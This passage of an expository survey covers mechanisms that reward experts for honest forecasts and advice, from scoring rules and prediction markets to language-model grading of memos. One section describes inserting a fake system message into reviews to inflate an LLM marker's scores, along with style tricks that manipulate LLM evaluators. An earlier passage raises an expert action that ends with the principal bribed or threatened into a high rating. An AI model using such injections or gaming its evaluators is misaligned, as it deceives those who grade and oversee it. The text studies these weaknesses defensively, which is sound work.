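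The last premise is that the experts reach an equilibrium. Honest reporting by both is always an equilibrium, so they have an obvious one to settle on. Until they do, the optimistic rule exposes the director to the errors of whichever expert overrates an action most. Small errors will usually still lead her to an action close to the best, but a large one could lead her to a bad action, and the expert who made it would face no penalty beyond a poor score.

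### Would two simpler jobs do?

In an online discussion of Hudson's proposal, Oesterheld objected that a principal with two equally informed experts can use a simpler scheme. She asks the first expert for a recommendation and pays him a share of her utility. She asks the second, who has no say in the decision, to forecast the outcome of the recommended action and pays him by an ordinary proper score. The principal then gets the best action and a full forecast for it, as she would under the joint score. The simpler scheme also keeps both experts honest if their beliefs differ.

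Hudson replied that the joint score doesn't require the principal to specify her utility function. If she could write down everything she cared about, she could train an AI system to pursue that directly and would need forecasts less. Oesterheld answered that a share doesn't require this either, because the principal only has to say how good the actual outcome was after it happens. Under Hudson's scheme, she has to compare probability distributions in advance, one for each action, which Oesterheld thought was much harder.

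Hudson argued that it was also safer, because a person who sees the likely consequences of each action can reject one with a consequence she dislikes, whereas an expert with a share will look for whatever action earns the highest rating. Oesterheld had the opposite worry, that experts would look for actions whose distributions of outcomes seem good to the person. These distributions can be very large, and people reason badly about risk, so Oesterheld would trust the person's judgement of a single outcome more.

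*Joint Scoring Rules* adds that rating the outcome afterwards can fail if the action changes what the principal wants or her ability to report it. An expert with a share might recommend an action that ends with someone bribing or threatening her into giving a high rating. If the forecasts mention this, she can refuse the action in advance. But the joint score still depends on her recording the outcome correctly, so it doesn't protect against an action that corrupts her records.

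After a discussion with Hudson's collaborator Johannes Treutlein, Oesterheld identified one clear advantage of the joint score. It can serve a principal who doesn't maximise expected utility, such as one who refuses any action with more than a 1% chance of bankruptcy. Oesterheld didn't consider this very important. The two simpler jobs seem better for our director, who can read her profits from audited accounts. The joint score is more useful if nobody can reliably rate the outcome afterwards but the principal can understand the forecasts beforehand.

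### Which outcomes belong on the form?

Understanding the forecasts gets harder as the list of outcomes grows. With five actions and twenty outcomes, each expert supplies 95 separate numbers. A shorter list is easier to read but may hide what matters. In Hudson and colleagues' software example, merging the columns hid the fact that most of the new system's failures would be major. The table shows whether the principal would keep the old software or deploy the new system under each of four forms, again treating merged outcomes as equally likely:

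| Columns on the form | Keep | Deploy | She |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four outcomes | 7.60 | 7.45 | keeps |
| Two good outcomes merged | 7.90 | 7.38 | keeps |
| Good outcomes merged, bad outcomes merged | 7.40 | 7.75 | deploys |
| Everything merged | 6.00 | 6.00 | keeps by default |

The principal needs three columns here if she wants a short form that leads to a decision no further detail could overturn. She needs only one if she just wants to make the same decision she would make with full information, because that decision is to keep the old software, which is already her default.

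No score can reliably make a single expert supply either kind. Suppose the new system had a 75% chance of exceeding its target, no chance of merely meeting it, and the same chances of failure as before. Deploying would then be worth 7.75 and would be the right choice. But if the form merges the two good outcomes, it looks the same as before. She would keep the old software in both cases and learn nothing about the new system from watching the old one, so she would have to pay the expert the same amount for that form, although in the second case it leaves out the deciding fact.

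### A second opinion and a rebuttal

Hudson and colleagues solve this by paying a second expert to find the missing detail. In the basic version, both experts know the full forecast, which the principal could consult but would find costly to work through. The first expert proposes a form. The second may repeat it or split some of its columns. If S₁ and S₂ measure the simplicity of the two forms on a scale from 0 to 1, the first expert receives

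2S₁ − S₂, minus 4 if the second form changes her decision,

and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose a one-column form has a simplicity of 1 and each extra column takes off a quarter. The software example then works out as follows:

| First expert proposes | Second expert's best reply | First expert receives |
|---|---|---|
| One column | Separate good from bad, so she deploys | −2.75 |
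| Good, bad | Split the bad column, so she keeps | −3.00 |
| Good, minor failure, major failure | Repeat it | 0.50 |
| All four outcomes | Repeat it | 0.25 |

The first expert does best with the three-column form. If the second expert split that form's good column, he would lose a quarter of a point and change nothing. In equilibrium, the second expert always repeats the first expert's form, and the principal gets the simplest form that no further detail could overturn.

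To get the simplest form that leads to the right decision, she can let the first expert reply by splitting columns again. He receives 4S₁ − 2S₂ + S₃, where S₃ is the simplicity of the final form. He gets 4 more if the second expert changed her decision and he changed it back, and 8 less if her final decision differs from the one his first form led to. Suppose he proposes one column. If the second expert splits it into good and bad, she would deploy, but the first can then split the bad column and change her decision back. He would receive 7 instead of the 3 he gets if the second expert says nothing, and the second expert would be worse off. So the second expert stays silent, and she makes the right decision from a form that she learns nothing from. If she wants to understand her decision as well as get it right, she should ask for the second opinion without letting the first expert reply.

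Hudson and colleagues also combine the second opinion with the joint score when the full forecast would be too long to write down. The second expert can then challenge either the columns or the probabilities. If the two experts' forecasts lead to different decisions, the principal multiplies the forecasting scores so that an expert would lose more by lying than they could gain by changing her decision.

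### Experiments with images and code

The first experiment used handwritten digits. One neural network, the judge, named a digit from the pixels another network revealed, so each extra pixel corresponded to a finer set of outcomes. The revealing network played both experts in turn. It scored higher for revealing fewer pixels and for adding pixels that changed the judge's answer, and it lost points if the next expert could change the answer by adding more. After 400 training steps, it revealed an average of 34.9 of the 784 pixels in a new image, and the judge named 98.6% of the digits correctly. When it had to use the same pixel positions for two images, it revealed 54.3 pixels, and the judge's accuracy per digit was the same.

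These sets were small and sufficient, but most could still be overturned. Hudson and colleagues checked them by adding up to 32 more pixels, chosen to shift the judge's answer as much as possible. With the basic training, only 41% of the sets for single images withstood this and matched the judge's answer for the whole image. Stricter training penalised the network if any of eight replies changed the answer, and counted much smaller shifts as changes. This raised the figure to 91% and the average set size to 71.5 pixels. In theory, nobody can overturn the sets at equilibrium, so the basic training had clearly not reached it.

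In the second experiment, language models wrote tests to help a judge choose between two solutions to a short programming problem. Each test divides the possible programs into those that pass and those that fail, so each added test gives the judge more detailed information. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests for pairs of faulty solutions, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged which solution was better from the test results, without seeing the code. When simply asked for tests, Opus wrote nearly 14. When pressed to be brief, it wrote just under two, but the judge then made more mistakes. Prompts that described the second-opinion or rebuttal scheme did better than the ordinary prompts on both brevity and accuracy. With one of them, Opus wrote 2.5 tests on average and the judge was right 86% of the time.

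In these trials Opus only read about the scores, and no second expert ever replied. The result therefore shows that the schemes make good instructions, but it doesn't test them as incentives. For that, Hudson and colleagues trained eight open models on the rewards, using a copy of each model as its judge. This time the judge could see the code. The table gives results for new problems in which one solution was clearly better:

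| Model | Tests before | Tests after | Judge correct before | Judge correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 3B | 3.98 | 4.98 | 85.6% | 77.7% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 5.16 | 2.48 | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 4.02 | 3.32 | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 4.08 | 1.80 | 94.0% | 85.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 3.39 | 3.58 | 93.1% | 94.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.23 | 3.07 | 95.4% | 93.6% |
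| Qwen 3.6 35B | 4.12 | 2.26 | 94.0% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 3.47 | 2.63 | 94.5% | 92.6% |

Five of the eight models wrote significantly fewer tests after training. The judge's accuracy fell for seven of the eight, but the fall was statistically significant only for Nemotron 3 Nano. About 95% of that model's answers were unusable before training, so its starting figures rest on very few cases. Hudson and colleagues conclude that the shorter sets mostly kept the information that mattered. But the judge's accuracy fell by six and nine percentage points for the two models that cut their tests by more than half, so a principal who trained an expert this way would need to check that it hadn't cut too many tests.

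## Several experts who each hold part of the evidence

Hudson's joint score works because both experts have the same beliefs, so each can expose the other's errors. But people usually hire a second consultant because he knows something the first doesn't. The principal then has to combine their knowledge, and she may not be able to do that from their probabilities alone.

### Why two honest forecasts may not be enough

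*Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three equally likely possibilities, adapted here to the launch. The director's product is sound, has a bad battery, or has a bad casing. One engineer has ruled out the battery fault and another has ruled out the casing fault. Each honestly reports a 50% chance that the product is sound, although their combined evidence proves that it is. If both had ruled out only the battery fault, they would also have reported 50%, and that would have been the right answer.

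Announcing the forecasts and asking again may not help. After the first round, each engineer can tell that the other has ruled out faults with a total probability of one third, but not which faults. They move to 100% if both assume that they ruled out different faults, and stay at 50% if both assume that they ruled out the same ones. Osipov and Osipov also consider engineers who think the overlap could be anything in between, and those engineers' forecasts settle at about 69%.

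For this reason, the standard model has experts report evidence instead of beliefs. Everyone starts with a common prior, which gives the probability of each combination of findings and how well each action would turn out under it. The experts differ only in what they have found since, so once they share their findings, they agree on what those findings imply. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this model, and also assume that every combination of findings is possible, so that honest experts can't contradict each other. A common prior is a strong assumption for an engineer and a market analyst, who may well disagree about what a finding means.

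### Scoring each expert on the others' reports

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme, each expert fills in the form described earlier, with the other experts' possible findings in place of the test results. He gives an Arrow–Debreu mean for each recommendation and also reports his own finding. The principal looks up what each expert recommends given the others' reports and takes the action with the most votes. She then pays each expert by a proper decision scoring rule, using the others' reports as the observed evidence.

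Here is a case with an engineer, who knows whether the product is sound, and an analyst, who knows whether demand is strong:

| Engineer finds | Analyst finds | Probability | Value of launching | Value of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Strong demand | 40% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sound | Weak demand | 10% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Faulty | Strong demand | 10% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Faulty | Weak demand | 40% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

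The director should launch only if both findings are good, which gives her an expected utility of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

An engineer who finds the product sound should expect an 80% chance that the analyst will report strong demand. He recommends launching in that case and delaying otherwise, with means of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Under the simple rule for a plan, the price of his assets is ½ × (0.64 + 0.04 + 0.5184 + 0.01), about 0.604, which is also his expected score. If the analyst reports strong demand and the launch makes a large profit, he receives 0.8 + 0.72 − 0.604 = 0.916. If the analyst reports weak demand and the delay leads to a modest profit, he receives 0.2 + 0.05 − 0.604, about −0.354.

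An expert's own finding doesn't appear in the formula for his score, but it can affect the director's choice of action. With two experts she needs a way to settle ties, so in this example she follows the engineer's plan if they disagree. An analyst who finds strong demand but reports weak demand then makes her delay a launch worth 0.9. Even if he adjusts his other numbers to allow for this, his expected score falls from 0.604 to 0.425.

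Honest reporting is an equilibrium of this scheme whatever the experts know, but there can be others. Suppose both experts always report good news and ignore each other's reports when they make their plans. Each can then predict the other's report with certainty, which raises the engineer's average score from about 0.51 to 0.72. Neither can gain by reporting honestly while the other does not. The director then relies on the engineer's finding alone, which costs her $100,000 on average. She could remove the temptation by paying both experts in fixed shares, since they would earn most when she used both findings well. However, they would then have no incentive to forecast accurately.

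### Why no expert may bet against the project

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that in what they call generic situations, every mechanism has the same limits as a score for a single expert, even if it uses a market or several rounds of discussion. A situation is generic for an expert if, given the others' reports, his own evidence could still imply any belief about their findings and about the outcome of every action. In such a situation, a mechanism that leads to the best action in equilibrium must pay him by a proper decision scoring rule.

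The proof treats the expert's behaviour as a report. An expert could always act as if he had different beliefs, but in equilibrium he doesn't gain by doing so, which is the condition for a scoring rule to be proper.

So no expert may profit from the project's failure. In particular, no expert may short-sell shares, that is, sell shares he doesn't own to gain if their value falls. In our case, a share that pays a dollar per unit of utility is worth 66 cents before anyone reports. An engineer who finds a fault knows that a share is now worth only 50 cents even under the best plan. If he sold short at 66 cents and then reported the fault, he would expect to gain 16 cents a share. But if he hid the fault and recommended launching, the share would be worth only 14 cents on average, and he would expect to gain 52 cents.

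Without short-selling, an engineer with bad news earns less than one with good news. Under the simple rule, he expects 0.425 if the product is faulty and 0.604 if it is sound. He still has no reason to hide a fault, because a bad launch would lower the value of his shares even further.

### Paying experts for changing a forecast

Prediction markets do reward bad news, because a trader earns money by moving the forecast towards the truth in either direction. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, calls the design we met earlier, which pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast, a market scoring rule. With one trader it is an ordinary scoring rule, and with many it becomes an automated market maker. In the logarithmic version, a trader who changes the forecast from p to q receives

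β ln q(ω) − β ln p(ω),

where ω is what happens and β, the liquidity parameter, sets the stakes. If β is $100, a trader who correctly lowers a probability from 50% to 10% expects to earn about $37. A trader who leaves the forecast alone earns nothing.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, points out that a group of traders costs the organiser no more than one trader does. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the organiser pays only the last score minus the first. If she opens with equal probabilities for n outcomes, she can lose at most β ln n, which is $69 for two outcomes and a β of $100. The logarithmic version is the only one in which a bet on one event given a second event leaves the second event's probability unchanged. For example, a bet on profits given a launch doesn't change the market's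 probability of a launch.

The usual argument for honesty in these markets applies only to a single trade. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025), for example, assumes that traders care only about their current payoff. A trader who can trade again later may prefer to mislead the others first and then make money by correcting them.

A principal who acts on the experts' advice can't generally pay them for how far they move her beliefs. Suppose that, given what she knows so far, launching is worth 0.6 and delaying 0.5. The engineer might find that launching is worth only 0.1 and delaying 0.6, and reporting this would save her $5 million on average. Or he might find nothing new. In both cases the best action is worth 0.6. If the two findings also imply the same beliefs about the other experts' reports, he must expect the same score from reporting either one. A strictly proper rule even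 gives positive expected rewards to an expert whose evidence turns out to be useless.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying for the value that each expert's information has in advance. In our case the director would delay if she had no advice, for an expected utility of 0.50. The table shows how much each finding would add:

| Expert | Value if she hears only him | Extra value if she also hears the other |
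|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $1.5 million | $200,000 |
| Analyst | $1.4 million | $100,000 |

She can set each expert's pay in proportion to either column, as a fixed sum or a number of shares. Because she does this before anyone reports, it doesn't affect their honesty, and it gives them a reason to acquire useful information. The choice of column matters because neither adds up to the $1.6 million that both findings are worth together. The first adds up to $2.9 million because the findings overlap, and the second adds up to only $300,000. She also has to know the common prior well enough to calculate these values.

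The principal has more freedom in how she pays the experts if one of them can make a claim that nothing the other says could overrule. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which the first expert has an even chance of learning which action is best, while the second knows the probability of each outcome of each action. If the first expert recommends an action, the principal always takes it. She can then divide the work into the two simpler jobs that Oesterheld proposed to Hudson, paying the first expert a share and the second by the Brier score. If the first expert is silent, she follows the second expert's recommendation and pays him by a proper decision scoring rule. She should give the first expert his share in that case too, or he would have a reason to guess.

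### Evidence markets

The market scoring rule rewards a trader's forecast but not the documents behind it. Hossain and colleagues change it so that traders can earn money from either. In their evidence markets, β falls as the total quality of the submitted evidence rises. A trader who changes the forecast from p to q and submits evidence receives

β(new) ln q(ω) − β(old) ln p(ω).

Suppose the forecast is 50%, and a trader submits a laboratory report that lowers β from $100 to $90. If he leaves the forecast alone, he receives 10 × ln 2, or $6.93, regardless of the outcome. At a forecast of 90%, the same report would have earned him only $3.25 on average, because the outcome was already less uncertain. If he concludes from the report that the probability is 80% and changes the forecast to match, he expects about $19 for the better forecast and $5 for the evidence.

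The organiser can still lose at most the original β times ln n, because the intermediate terms cancel as before. When one trader submits evidence, later traders have less to gain from improving the forecast. If an outside event settles the market, a trader does best to report his true belief and submit all his evidence, unless he is already certain of the result.

*Markets That Explain Themselves*, a post by Gensyn, where some of the paper's authors work, gives the example of a lawyer who earns money from a market without betting in it. The market compares two AI models on contract review and pays her for submitting a clause that one model misreads and the other gets right.

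No outside event will ever show which model is better, so the evidence itself has to settle this market. Hossain and colleagues close it after a fixed number of items and work out the fraction that supports each alternative. They then draw the winner at random, with better-supported alternatives more likely to win. A "temperature" setting controls how random the draw is. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by withholding evidence that would hurt his bet, but it also makes the result less reliable. Take a market with two alternatives and 100 items, 10 of which belong to one trader:

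| Temperature | Most he can shift the odds by withholding | Chance that an alternative with 90% support beats one with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percentage points | 69% |
| 0.1 | 50 percentage points | 99.97% |

The middle column comes from a general bound that Hossain and colleagues prove, so the true effect may be smaller. They show that the organiser can make the gain from withholding evidence as small as desired by setting a high enough temperature. Gensyn argues that the randomness of the draw doesn't matter, since the draw only determines who gets paid and anyone can read the answer from the evidence. This is reasonable if the organiser wants the evidence, but the market's forecast then predicts the result of a random draw.

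The results depend heavily on the measure of quality. For comparing AI models, Hossain and colleagues score each question by dividing the number of models that fail it by the number that get it right. With four models, a question that only one can answer scores 3, a question that two can answer scores 1, and a question that all or none can answer scores 0. For markets that an outside event will settle, they add up how far each submission of evidence moves a language model's forecast. This measure can reward traders for splitting up their evidence. Suppose one document would move the forecast from 50% to 80% and another would move it back. A trader who submits them together gets no credit, but a trader who submits them one at a time gets credit for both movements.

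Hossain and colleagues support the design with proofs and a running example, but no experiments. They assume that traders already have their evidence, so the model leaves out the effort and expense of finding it. The guarantees also apply only to forecasts, not decisions. If the director used such a market to choose between launching and delaying, traders could again profit by steering her.

### When explanations improve a pooled forecast

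Srinivasan and colleagues ask how much a principal gains when experts explain their forecasts. In their model of a yes-or-no event, each expert's information consists of small independent pieces, and any two experts share a fraction ρ of their information. An expert who gives only a probability reports the total of his pieces. If he gives his reasons, he shows which pieces he has, so nobody counts the same piece twice.

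The model measures belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". Independent pieces of evidence simply add up on this scale. Let τ be the average distance that one expert's information moves the log-odds towards the truth. If t experts report only probabilities, the best way to combine them moves the log-odds by an average of

tτ / (1 + (t − 1)ρ).

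If they also give reasons, the principal can add up what is new in each report. The second expert contributes (1 − ρ)τ, and each later expert contributes less than the one before. How quickly the new information runs out depends on another parameter, α, between 0 and 1. The table shows the average movement for τ = 1 and ρ = 0.5:

| Experts | Probabilities only | With reasons, α = 1 | With reasons, α = 0.5 |
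|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.63 |
| Limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.71 |

A movement of 2.00 takes an even chance to 88%, and a movement of 2.71 takes it to 94%. If new information runs out quickly, reasons only help the group reach the same forecast with fewer experts. If it runs out slowly, reasons give the group a better forecast than it could get from any number of probabilities without reasons. Reasons add nothing if the experts have no information in common, because their evidence adds up, or if they all have the same information, because one expert is enough.

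In the supervisor scheme described earlier, the principal must still pay each expert enough to cover the time he spends writing his reasons. If an explanation takes $200 worth of an expert's time and he expects it to improve the supervisor's logarithmic score by 0.05, the principal must pay him more than $4,000 per point. The rate must be higher for later experts because they have less to add.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasts and honest reasons are then an equilibrium, but the incentive to give honest reasons is weaker. An expert loses money if he misstates his probability, but earns just as much if he gives false reasons that lead to the same probability. So they propose also paying him for the accuracy of the supervisor's later forecasts, which will be worse if later experts can't tell what he knew. They leave experiments to future work.

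### What each mechanism needs

Osipov and Osipov go furthest in removing the need for an observed outcome. Everyone gets the same amount of play money to trade on a hypothesis, and can post evidence in a public chat. When trading has stopped for long enough, the organiser draws the result at random, using the final price as the probability of "true". She then gives out real rewards in proportion to each person's play money.

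In their example, the price starts at one third. The first engineer buys, then posts his battery results, and the price rises to one half. The second engineer then buys and posts his casing results, and the price rises to one. This works if everyone expects the others to trade as if the truth would settle the market. If they all expected a final price of 20% whatever the evidence, 20% would be the fair price.

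| Mechanism | Common prior | Measure of evidence quality | Observed outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme | Yes | No, but she must list the possible findings in advance | The principal's utility |
| Market scoring rule | Not for an honest single trade, but traders need to know how their information overlaps | No | Yes |
| Evidence market | No | Yes | Only if an outside event settles it |
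| Paid explanations | Yes, including the amount of overlap | No, but the supervisor must understand the reasons | Yes, in the main version |
| Play-money market with chat | Yes, for public information | No, but traders must be able to verify the evidence | No |

Only Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme is designed for experts whose reports determine what the principal does. Our director could still use an evidence market or paid explanations to forecast the reliability test, because she chooses whether to launch or delay after the result. She would only have to exclude anyone who can influence the test.

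## Scoring advice written in ordinary language

The scoring rules described so far need numerical answers, but most experts write memos. The director could ask a language model to compare a memo with what later happened and score it out of ten. These scores often agree well with a human's, but nothing ensures that experts get the highest score by being honest. In *Elicitation GPT*, Wu and Hartline (2024) use the language model only to turn the text into answers to fixed questions, which they then score with a proper scoring rule.

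### From a memo to a score

Wu and Hartline designed their method, ElicitationGPT, for courses in which students review each other's homework and the instructor has to mark the reviews. The instructor's own review of the same homework serves as the truth. In the launch case, the expert could write a memo about the product, and the director could score it against the laboratory's written test report. She would also need the laboratory's reports on similar products. The method then has four steps:

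1. The language model reads all the laboratory's reports and lists the points they raise, such as whether the battery overheats.
2. It answers yes or no to each point for each report. The share of yes answers becomes the prior probability for that point.
3. It reads the expert's memo and answers yes, no or "don't know" to each point. Silence counts as "don't know".
4. A proper scoring rule compares the expert's answers with those from the report on this product, and the director averages the scores.

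Wu and Hartline assume that on each point the expert either knows the truth or knows only the prior, so "don't know" stands for the prior probability. Suppose the battery overheats in 20% of similar products. One of their rules then gives these scores:

| The memo says | Laboratory finds overheating | Laboratory finds none |
|---|---|---|
| The battery overheats | 1 | 0.375 |
| It doesn't overheat | 0 | 0.625 |
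| "Don't know", or nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(The formula printed in the paper swaps two of these values. With the printed version, an expert who knew nothing would expect 0.575 from denying that the battery overheats.)

An expert who learns the truth before writing has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7. An expert who knows only the prior has an expected score of 0.5 whatever he writes. Because bluffing does not lower his expected score, the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

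### Agreement with instructors

Wu and Hartline tested the method on 628 student reviews from two undergraduate algorithms classes and a graduate class in mechanism design. They ranked the students in each class by average score, then compared this ranking with the instructor's marks for the same reviews and with the students' overall grades. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

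They tried four versions of the scoring rule. The most consistent one counts only the two topics with the most points. Without this filter, easy remarks about clarity or length can earn as much credit as finding a mistake in a proof. The table gives the correlations for that version and its rivals, with the graduate class last:

| Ranking by | Correlation with instructor's marks | Correlation with overall grades |
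|---|---|---|
| ElicitationGPT | 0.65, 0.65, 0.63 | 0.65, 0.63, 0.59 |
| Language model marking directly | 0.84, 0.73, 0.43 | 0.58, 0.46, 0.43 |
| Quadratic score for students' numerical reviews | 0.74, 0.74, 0.32 | 0.31, 0.42, −0.19 |
| Instructor's marks | | 0.55, 0.48, 0.47 |

Direct marking agreed better with the instructor in the undergraduate classes. But ElicitationGPT predicted overall grades better than the instructor's marks did in all three classes, by a wide margin in two, even though those grades partly depend on marks for peer review. Wu and Hartline conclude that the instructor's marks are noisier. That may be right, but each class had only 12 to 24 reviewers, and Wu and Hartline chose this version of ElicitationGPT after seeing the results of all four.

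The method also needs a capable language model. These results come from GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, the same version's correlation with the instructor's scores fell to 0.18 and 0.11 in the two algorithms classes, mainly because the weaker model grouped the points badly.

### Fitting the rule to human marks

Many proper rules could be used for the marking in step 4. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) chooses the one that best reproduces a set of reference marks. Each point has six possible scores, one for each combination of the reviewer's three possible answers and the two possible truths. A computer adjusts these scores to minimise the squared difference from the reference marks, subject to two conditions. A reviewer who knows the truth must do at least as well by stating it as by giving any other answer, and a reviewer who knows only the prior must do at least as well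 by saying "don't know".

Lu and colleagues used the two algorithms classes, with reference marks out of ten from either the instructor or a language model:

| Rule | Squared error, instructor | Correlation | Squared error, language model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted rule | 1.73 | 0.72 | 2.00 | 0.71 |
| Same mark for every review | 3.74 | | 4.14 | |
| ElicitationGPT, averaging all points | 9.54 | 0.29 | 7.05 | 0.33 |

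These correlations are for individual reviews, and Wu and Hartline's are for each student's average, so the two aren't comparable. In the assignment that Lu and colleagues examine closely, the fitted rule gives more weight to whether the reviewer judged the solution's correctness properly than to comments on presentation.

A close fit doesn't show that the rule gives strong incentives. Giving every review the same mark is also proper and beats the unfitted rules on squared error, but it gives reviewers no incentive. A proper score can also include an amount that depends only on the truth, and Lu and colleagues find that some points affect the mark whatever the reviewer says about them. The rule can then fit the instructor's marks partly by predicting which homework led to high marks for its reviewers. It may also overfit, since each assignment has its own list of points and only about 23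 reviews.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that honesty is optimal assumes that the language model reads the texts correctly. Lu and colleagues state, however, that the method remains proper if the model misreads each answer in the expert's memo less than half the time, provided it reads the truth correctly. If the model instead reversed the expert's answers 60% of the time, an expert who knew that the battery overheats would expect a score of 0.4 from saying so and 0.6 from denying it.

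The points must also be independent of the memo. If the model draws up a poor list from the laboratory's reports, the director rewards the wrong information, but the expert still has no reason to lie. If the model also takes points from the expert's memo, he can fill the memo with facts that anyone could read off the box, such as the colour of the casing. If he knows nothing about the battery but adds nine such facts, each true of half the products, his average score rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The method also needs comparable reports, which a director making a one-off decision may not have.

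The assumption about beliefs is the least realistic for expert advice. Suppose the expert thinks there is a 30% chance that the battery overheats, compared with a prior of 20%. His expected score is 0.5 if he says "don't know", but 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.375 ≈ 0.56 if he says that it overheats. He therefore expects a higher score for asserting something he thinks is probably false. Lu and colleagues note that text can express intermediate probabilities, for example by calling a claim "likely". A director could score those with an ordinary proper rule, but the language model would then have to estimate the probability the expert meant by "likely".

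### When the text influences its marker

A language model that marks a memo directly may also follow instructions in it. Wu and Hartline added a fake system message to student reviews, asking for a slightly higher mark. The average mark rose by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though they had instructed the model to watch for such tricks and give zero if it detected one.

ElicitationGPT has some protection against uninformed reviewers even if its language model extracts answers from reviews inaccurately. Wu and Hartline prove that a reviewer who hasn't looked at the homework can't expect to score higher than he would by answering "don't know", whatever text he submits. He might insert a malicious instruction that controls which answers the model extracts from his review, but he doesn't know which answers will match the instructor's. The proof doesn't cover a reviewer who has done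 some work and knows what errors the model makes.

Less blatant tricks can work too. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) rewrote texts in a different style, added empty sentences or made every claim more extreme. In tests on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, direct marking by a language model agreed best with human ratings but could be manipulated in these ways.

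Metrics that estimate mutual information (how much one text reveals about another) resisted it better. In theory, rewriting a memo without adding information can't increase what it reveals about an independent reference text. One version splits the reference into statements and asks a language model whether the memo supports each one. It then repeats this with a reference on an unrelated subject and subtracts the result. A memo full of generic praise gains little, because it supports statements in both references.

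The protection is only approximate, since the language model has to estimate the mutual information. Mutual information also isn't the same as honesty, because an expert who always wrote the opposite of what he believed would reveal as much as an honest one to anyone who knew his habit.

### Keeping the memo away from the verdict

Under Della Penna's rule, a report may influence the director's decision but not the result used to score its author. She can apply this rule through a method called settlement factorization. She first turns each report into a fixed record of its claims, forecasts and sources, and may use all these records in her decision. She then scores each expert against a result, called a scoring label, that she produces without using his report. The label may depend on her decision, the other experts' evidence and outside data such as hidden tests or audits. Any written explanation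 of the outcome comes from these records and can't change what anyone is paid.

In practice, the expert may still have some influence on the evaluator. He may have written a summary that the evaluator reads, or the evaluator may be a copy of the model that wrote the report. Della Penna cites evidence that language models favour their own writing, so using separate prompts doesn't guarantee independence.

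The leakage, ε, measures how much the probabilities for the actual label differ from those for a reference label that the expert can't influence. It is the largest possible difference in the probability of any event, with the decision and the available information held fixed. The sensitivity, L, is the most that the expert's expected payment for a given report can change per unit of that difference. L is at most the gap between the highest and lowest payments for the same report.

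Let γ be the least that an expert can expect to lose by misreporting under the reference label. Della Penna proves that under the actual label he still expects to lose at least

γ − 2Lε.

The factor of two arises because leakage can lower the score of an honest report by Lε and raise the score of a dishonest one by the same amount. If the expert cares about the decision itself, γ has to cover that interest as well.

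Suppose a language model reads the laboratory's notes and judges whether the product passed, and the director scores the expert's forecast by the Brier rule. To keep γ above zero, she allows only five forecasts: 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. We assume his beliefs also take only these values. The smallest lie is then 20 percentage points and lowers his expected score by 2 × 0.2² = 0.08, so γ is 0.08. A 90% forecast scores 0.98 after a pass and −0.62 after a fail, so L is 1.6. Honesty is guaranteed to remain optimal if ε is below 0.08 / (2 × 1.6), or 2.5 percentage points.

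Now suppose the model also sees the expert's memo and responds to its tone. A cautious memo makes it less likely to rule that the product passed, by ε, and a confident memo makes it more likely by the same amount. An expert who believes 70% can report that cautiously or claim 90% confidently:

| Leakage ε | Largest possible loss, 2Lε | Expected score for 70% | Expected score for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
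| 0 | 0 | 0.580 | 0.500 |
| 1 point | 0.032 | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| 2.5 points | 0.080 | 0.560 | 0.540 |
| 4 points | 0.128 | 0.548 | 0.564 |

At 2.5 points the guarantee no longer applies, but he still does best by reporting honestly because an honest 70% forecast is less sensitive than the bound assumes. At 4 points he does better by exaggerating. If he could report any percentage, a tiny exaggeration would barely lower his expected score. Then γ would be zero, and the guarantee would not cover any leakage, however small.

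Random audits can reduce the leakage from ε to (1 − p)ε, where p is the probability that the director uses the reference label. If ε is 4 points, she would have to audit more than 37.5% of the time to restore the guarantee. The chance of an audit must not depend on the expert's report, or he could limit his lies to reports that are unlikely to be audited.

The director can't prove that leakage is small just by testing her evaluator, because she might miss a trick that works. Della Penna suggests differential privacy, which adds random noise to the label so that changing the memo can multiply the probability of any verdict by at most e^δ. The leakage is at most 1 − e^(−δ), so a limit of 2.5 points requires a δ of about 0.025. But the noise also makes the label less informative, which reduces γ.

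Scoring an expert against a benchmark that leaves out his own report can strengthen his incentive to be honest, even if nobody tries to manipulate the evaluator. Suppose eleven experts each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and the principal follows the majority. One report changes the majority only if the other ten split evenly, which happens about 10% of the time. If she pays everyone according to the shared decision and the true state, an expert gains at most 10% of the range of payments by being honest. If she pays him for agreeing with the majority of the other ten, and they are honest, he gains about 32%.

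These are theoretical results. Della Penna proposes four experiments, including one that gradually reveals a report to its evaluator, and ways to measure leakage, but reports no data or deployment.

### Probabilities and plain assertions

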